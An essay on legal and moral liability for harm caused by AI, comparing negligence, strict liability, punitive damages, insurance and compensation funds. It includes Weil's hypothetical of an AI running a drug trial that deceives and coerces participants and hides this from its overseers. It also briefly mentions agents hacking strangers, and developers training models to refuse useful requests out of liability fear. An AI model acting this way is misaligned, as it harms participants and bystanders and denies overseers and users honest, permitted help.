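In his essay *Moral Luck* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Nagel examined the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. He accepted its appeal, since we usually stop blaming people once we learn they could not help what they did, but he noticed that we apply it inconsistently. He imagined a lorry driver who carelessly puts off having his brakes checked and then kills a child who runs into the road. We blame him far more than an equally careless driver who never meets a child, although neither driver controlled whether a child ran into the road.

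Negligence law follows the same pattern. If two companies skip the same safety test and only one of their chatbots injures anyone, only that company pays. Luck can also affect how much it pays. In *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), an employer's carelessness left a worker with a burn on his lip. The burn triggered a cancer he was already prone to, and the employer had to pay for his death.

This is not enough to justify strict liability, because both of Nagel's drivers were careless. Luck increased what one of them had to answer for, but he was already at fault. Nagel thought that a driver who had taken every care would feel terrible about the child's death but would have no reason to blame himself.

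People sometimes have to pay for damage even when they are not to blame. In *Vincent v Lake Erie* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves repeatedly threw it against the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court thought the crew had acted sensibly, but it made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense.

"Answering for" something can mean deserving blame or owing compensation. The control principle is convincing about blame but less so about compensation, because if the developer doesn't pay, the victim bears the loss, and the victim usually had even less control.

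### Is there a responsibility gap?

A developer may control how often a kind of output occurs, as OpenAI's goblins showed, even though it does not control each output. The moral argument holds only if the developer also could not have reduced that rate.

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that such cases would become common. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps changing its own behaviour as it learns, neither can, and Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold either responsible. He thought society would not realistically give up these machines, so it would have to face harms for which nobody is responsible.

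An obvious reply is that the developer did control the decision to build and release the machine. Philosophers call this approach tracing. A driver may be too drunk to steer, but we trace responsibility for the crash back to the decision to drink. Abungu's argument about abstraction choices likewise traces developers' responsibility back to their earlier decision to use an opaque design.

Tracing works for the drunk driver because everyone knows what drunk driving leads to. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas imagines a teenager who makes himself callous to become popular and, many years later, callously sacks some employees. He chose to become that sort of person, but at 15 he could hardly have foreseen the sackings. A developer is somewhere between the two. It knows that its model will fail in ways it cannot predict and that some of those failures may hurt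 people.

The drunk driver also did something wrong at the start, whereas releasing a useful and carefully tested model may not be wrong. If it isn't, there is no blame to trace. Tracing does answer Matthias's claim that nobody had control over anything relevant, but we need a reason other than blame to explain why a developer should pay for the results of a reasonable decision.

### Who is best placed to weigh the risk?

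One such reason comes from the economics of accidents. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, a translation of an article from the Yale Law Journal, compare strict liability with Judge Hand's formula for negligence, which requires a court to decide whether a precaution was worth its cost. They would have the court decide only which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", then bears the loss and can decide which precautions are worthwhile.

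This test still depends on control, but differently from negligence. The court compares the parties' general ability to manage the risk, and does not have to find that anyone could have prevented this particular accident at a reasonable cost. A party can be the best placed to manage a risk without being able to stop every accident.

The developer will not always be the one who should bear the loss. The developer of the translation model that occasionally drops the word "not" has published the error rate, and a law firm using the model knows which clauses in a contract would be ruinous if reversed. The firm should probably bear the loss, because paying someone to read those clauses may be cheaper than anything the developer could do. Suzanne Adams, by contrast, was not the person using ChatGPT and was not in a position to take such precautions.

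Sometimes one party understands a risk and another has the power to reduce it. Calabresi and Hirschoff accept that a court must then weigh the two parties' relative advantages. Weighing them could be almost as hard as judging a precaution directly, especially with an open-weight model, where the developer may understand a fault that only the person running the model can correct.

The article also separates preventing accidents from paying for them. Under the Hand formula, victims bear the cost of accidents that were not worth preventing. Calabresi and Hirschoff show that reversing the rule, so that injurers bear those costs unless the victim could have avoided the accident more cheaply, would in theory lead to equally good precautions. So even if we knew which precautions a developer should take, we would still have to decide who pays for the harm that remains.

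### Putting a price on release

A developer that takes reasonable care can still cause more harm by releasing more models or serving more people. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, distinguishes this level of activity from the level of care. A careful driver who is liable only for negligence has no legal reason to drive less, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. Careful taxi companies don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so their fares leave out that cost and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, the fares would include it.

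Suppose that each year an AI service earns its developer $3 million and causes $5 million of harm to outsiders that no reasonable precaution would prevent. If courts consider only whether the developer took reasonable precautions, it pays nothing for this harm and keeps the service running. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $2 million a year, so it would raise its prices, offer the service to fewer people or close it.

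Ramakrishnan proposes that courts could reach a similar result under negligence law by treating the release itself as careless. That might work for a dangerous new model, but a jury seems less likely to decide that a developer should have served eight million people instead of ten million. Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury hold a lorry driver liable for taking a longer, more scenic route.

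A weakness of strict liability is that users have less reason to limit their own use if the developer always compensates them. A law firm that could recover its losses whenever the model dropped a "not" from a contract might send more high-risk contracts through it. Shavell proves that no liability rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is therefore most attractive when the victim is a bystander who could not reasonably have done anything differently.

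### Tigers, dogs and reservoirs

The law already imposes strict liability for some things their owners cannot fully control. Someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable if it mauls a visitor, however strong the cage was. Under the traditional rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that the dog was unusually dangerous, but many American states have replaced that rule with stricter ones for dog bites.

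Courts judge how dangerous a wild animal is by its species. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog barked at a circus elephant, and the elephant chased the dog and injured two performers. The judge accepted that this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but held the circus strictly liable because elephants as a species are dangerous.

If the law treats AI models like tigers, developers will be strictly liable for harm their models cause, even if the models behaved perfectly in testing. If it treats them like dogs, a developer will be strictly liable only after learning that a model has a particular harmful tendency, such as deleting files. The rule for dogs makes sense partly because people have lived with dogs for thousands of years and know what to expect from an ordinary one, whereas nobody has comparable experience of a model released last month. But some AI, such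 as a spelling checker, is far less dangerous than a tiger, so a single rule for all AI would be a mistake.

Strict liability also covers "abnormally dangerous" activities. The doctrine goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity qualifies if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example.

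Under this test, lack of control supports liability rather than excusing it. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, and the appeal court refused to hold its manufacturer strictly liable for shipping it. The court reasoned that careful maintenance could prevent such leaks, so negligence law was enough. If the manufacturer had shown that no amount of care could prevent them, it would have strengthened the case for holding it strictly liable. Henson (2024) applies similar reasoning to AI in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, arguing that strict liability suits a technology whose creators admit that they do not know what it can do.

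It is doubtful that courts would extend the rule to AI. Weil says that training a frontier model is clearly not a common activity, because it takes so much computing power, but expects people to dispute whether the risk is great enough. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many developers, which would make the activity common. The law would then become more lenient as the total danger grew. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, calls the requirement that an activity be uncommon an error, because a common activity can be just as dangerous as a rare one.

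Another problem Ramakrishnan raises is that courts have generally not applied the rule to people who sell dangerous things for others to use. The courts reason that the danger of a gun lies in its misuse, not its sale. That reasoning would protect a developer whose customer uses a model to attack a power station, but it would offer much less protection to a developer whose own agents attacked someone during a test.

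### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil wants to make strict liability the centre of AI governance. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares advanced AI to a neighbour's pet tiger. But making developers pay for the harm they cause would not be enough by itself, because no company could pay for the worst disasters. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that such disasters account for most of the expected harm from AI.

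Weil would therefore make developers pay for some disasters that did not happen. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

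0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

The court would award $10 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages ($20 million to each participant). A developer that expected such awards would have a reason to reduce the risk of catastrophe before one occurred.

The $2 billion figure is right only if every developer that takes this risk ends up in court over a smaller accident. If only one such system in ten fails in a small and visible way first, the award would have to be $20 billion for developers to pay $2 billion on average. As these warnings become rarer, the required award grows until it would bankrupt the company. Weil acknowledges that the approach works badly if warnings are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones.

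The risk estimate is also uncertain. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% and another at 2%, the award could range from $200 million to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy for reducing catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one real system failed. This is a fair reply, but a regulator can revise a mistaken rule more easily than a court can return $20 billion.

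American law would have to change first. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which few claimants could prove against a careful developer. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation. *TXO v Alliance* (1993) gives Weil some support. The court upheld an award more than 500 times the actual damages, partly because of the harm the defendant's scheme could have caused, though that defendant had acted in bad faith.

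### What strict liability might cost

Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence rests largely on benefits that developers are not paid for. Suppose the service in the example, which earns $3 million and causes $5 million of harm, also brings $4 million of benefits to people who pay nothing for it. The service would then be worth $2 million a year to society, but strict liability would still make it unprofitable.

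Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits separately. In principle, a $4 million subsidy solves the problem. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change how the developer trains its model to answer individual requests. If someone asks for code that could be misused but probably won't be, even a heavily subsidised developer would prefer the model to refuse, because the developer would gain nothing from the answer and might have to pay for a resulting attack. Only a subsidy for each useful kind of answer would correct this, and no government could run such a scheme. Weil similarly objects that negligence, by letting developers avoid paying for some harms, is itself a badly targeted subsidy.

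I'd give Ramakrishnan the better of this exchange for harm that users cause with help from a model.

He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a crypto wallet. Making the developer pay for the theft would discourage good teaching. The objection is weaker when the model itself does the damage, because an agent's hacking a stranger during routine work rarely has an offsetting benefit.

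Liability can also drive useful products off the market. American vaccine makers faced so many lawsuits in the 1980s that several stopped production, and Congress moved most claims to a compensation fund. Small AI developers may be especially exposed. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) reports the legal scholar Kevin Frazier's concern that differences in liability rules between states would put small developers at a disadvantage. A small company may have low expected damages, but a $200,000 insurance premium that a large developer could easily afford might put it out of business. Exempting small companies would leave the people they injure without compensation, so helping them with premiums seems fairer.

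Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove that a missing precaution would have worked, but must still prove, as under negligence, that the defendant's model caused the harm. After a cyberattack, the victim may be unable to tell which open-weight model the attacker used, whereas a hosted model leaves logs. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for releasing models in the less traceable form. Under negligence, a court might at least find that choice careless.

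Bankruptcy also limits what both rules can achieve. Strict liability gives a company little reason to reduce the risk of a disaster that would ruin it anyway, and negligence gives it more reason only if extra care might clear it in court. Neither rule compensates victims once the company has failed.

### What insurance can do

Insurance can make sure there is money for victims, and its premiums can make a developer pay now for a distant risk. But it cannot replace liability, because a developer that owes its victims nothing has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that insurance alone will not make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

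Weil would require developers to buy more insurance as their models' potentially dangerous abilities increase. A developer could deploy a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money instead. Deployment would then depend on someone more cautious than the developer, but insurers would also gain much of the power of a licensing authority.

Insurers care only about losses up to the policy limit. Suppose a developer with $5 billion in assets buys $20 billion of cover against a disaster that would cost $200 billion. Together, the two companies have $25 billion at stake, an eighth of the harm, and the insurer has no more reason than the developer to worry about the rest. The insurer may also struggle to set a premium, because there are few past claims to learn from and one fault in a popular model could injure thousands of customers at once.

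Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2019), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose a guarantee fund, financed at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate people when harm was legally unforeseeable or damages would be too difficult to recover in court. They model it on guarantee schemes in finance, and think strict liability avoids the problem of foreseeability without solving it. A fund can pay people quickly without proof of fault. But equal contributions would not make more dangerous developers pay more.

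### When nobody could have stopped it

Suppose an ambulance crew uses an AI interpreter to talk to a patient. She says she is allergic to penicillin, but the system mistranslates this as saying she takes it regularly. The crew give her penicillin and she suffers a severe reaction, which costs her $5 million in care and lost earnings. The developer had run every test known at the time. Researchers later trace the error to a previously unknown kind of fault, and agree that no existing method could have detected or suppressed it. No human interpreter was available, and the system has saved many lives.

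| Approach | Who bears the $5 million loss? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moral control principle | The patient, unless there is some other reason to move the loss | Nobody is to blame |
| Responsibility gap | The patient, by default | Neither the maker nor the operator could predict the error |
| Tracing | The developer, if it knowingly accepted a risk of this general kind | It controlled the decision to release |
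| Negligence | The patient | The developer took reasonable care, and the release was justified |
| Cheapest cost avoider | Probably the developer | It was better placed than the patient to weigh the risk and pay for research |
| Pricing the activity | The developer | The price of the service should include the harm it causes |
| Wild-animal rule | The developer | Care is no defence |
| Traditional rule for pets | The patient | The developer had no reason to know of the vice |
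| Abnormally dangerous activity | Probably the patient | Interpreting is not dangerous enough |
| Weil's proposal | The developer, if the interpreter counts as advanced AI | Liability is strict, with punitive damages only if the error revealed a risk of catastrophe |
| Guarantee fund | The AI industry, perhaps with public money | The harm was unforeseeable |

Nobody controlled the error, so control over it cannot settle this case. The developer chose to release the system and the ambulance service chose to use it, but the patient controlled neither decision. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) draws a similar contrast between a driver who chooses an autonomous car and a hospital patient who does not know that doctors are using AI. It seems unfair to leave the whole loss with the one person who had no choice, when everyone else who used the interpreter benefited from it.

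Spreading the loss might cost very little per call. If the interpreter handles ten million calls a year and makes one such error, an extra 50 cents a call would cover the loss. Under strict liability, the developer could add this to its price, or a fund could collect it as a levy. The patient would receive the same amount either way.

Making the developer pay could not have prevented this error, but it would encourage research into preventing the next one, which Weil considers a major advantage of strict liability over negligence. A developer that found a way to prevent the error would save the full 50 cents a call under strict liability, but nothing under a flat levy unless the fund lowered the developer's contribution. But if ambulance services could not afford the higher price under strict liability, they might lose an interpreter that saves lives, and a publicly supported fund would be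 better.

Much of this disagreement would disappear once researchers published the cause of the error and an affordable way to prevent it. If the developer ignored their work and the interpreter injured another patient in the same way, that patient could win a negligence claim, and could even win under the old rule for dogs.
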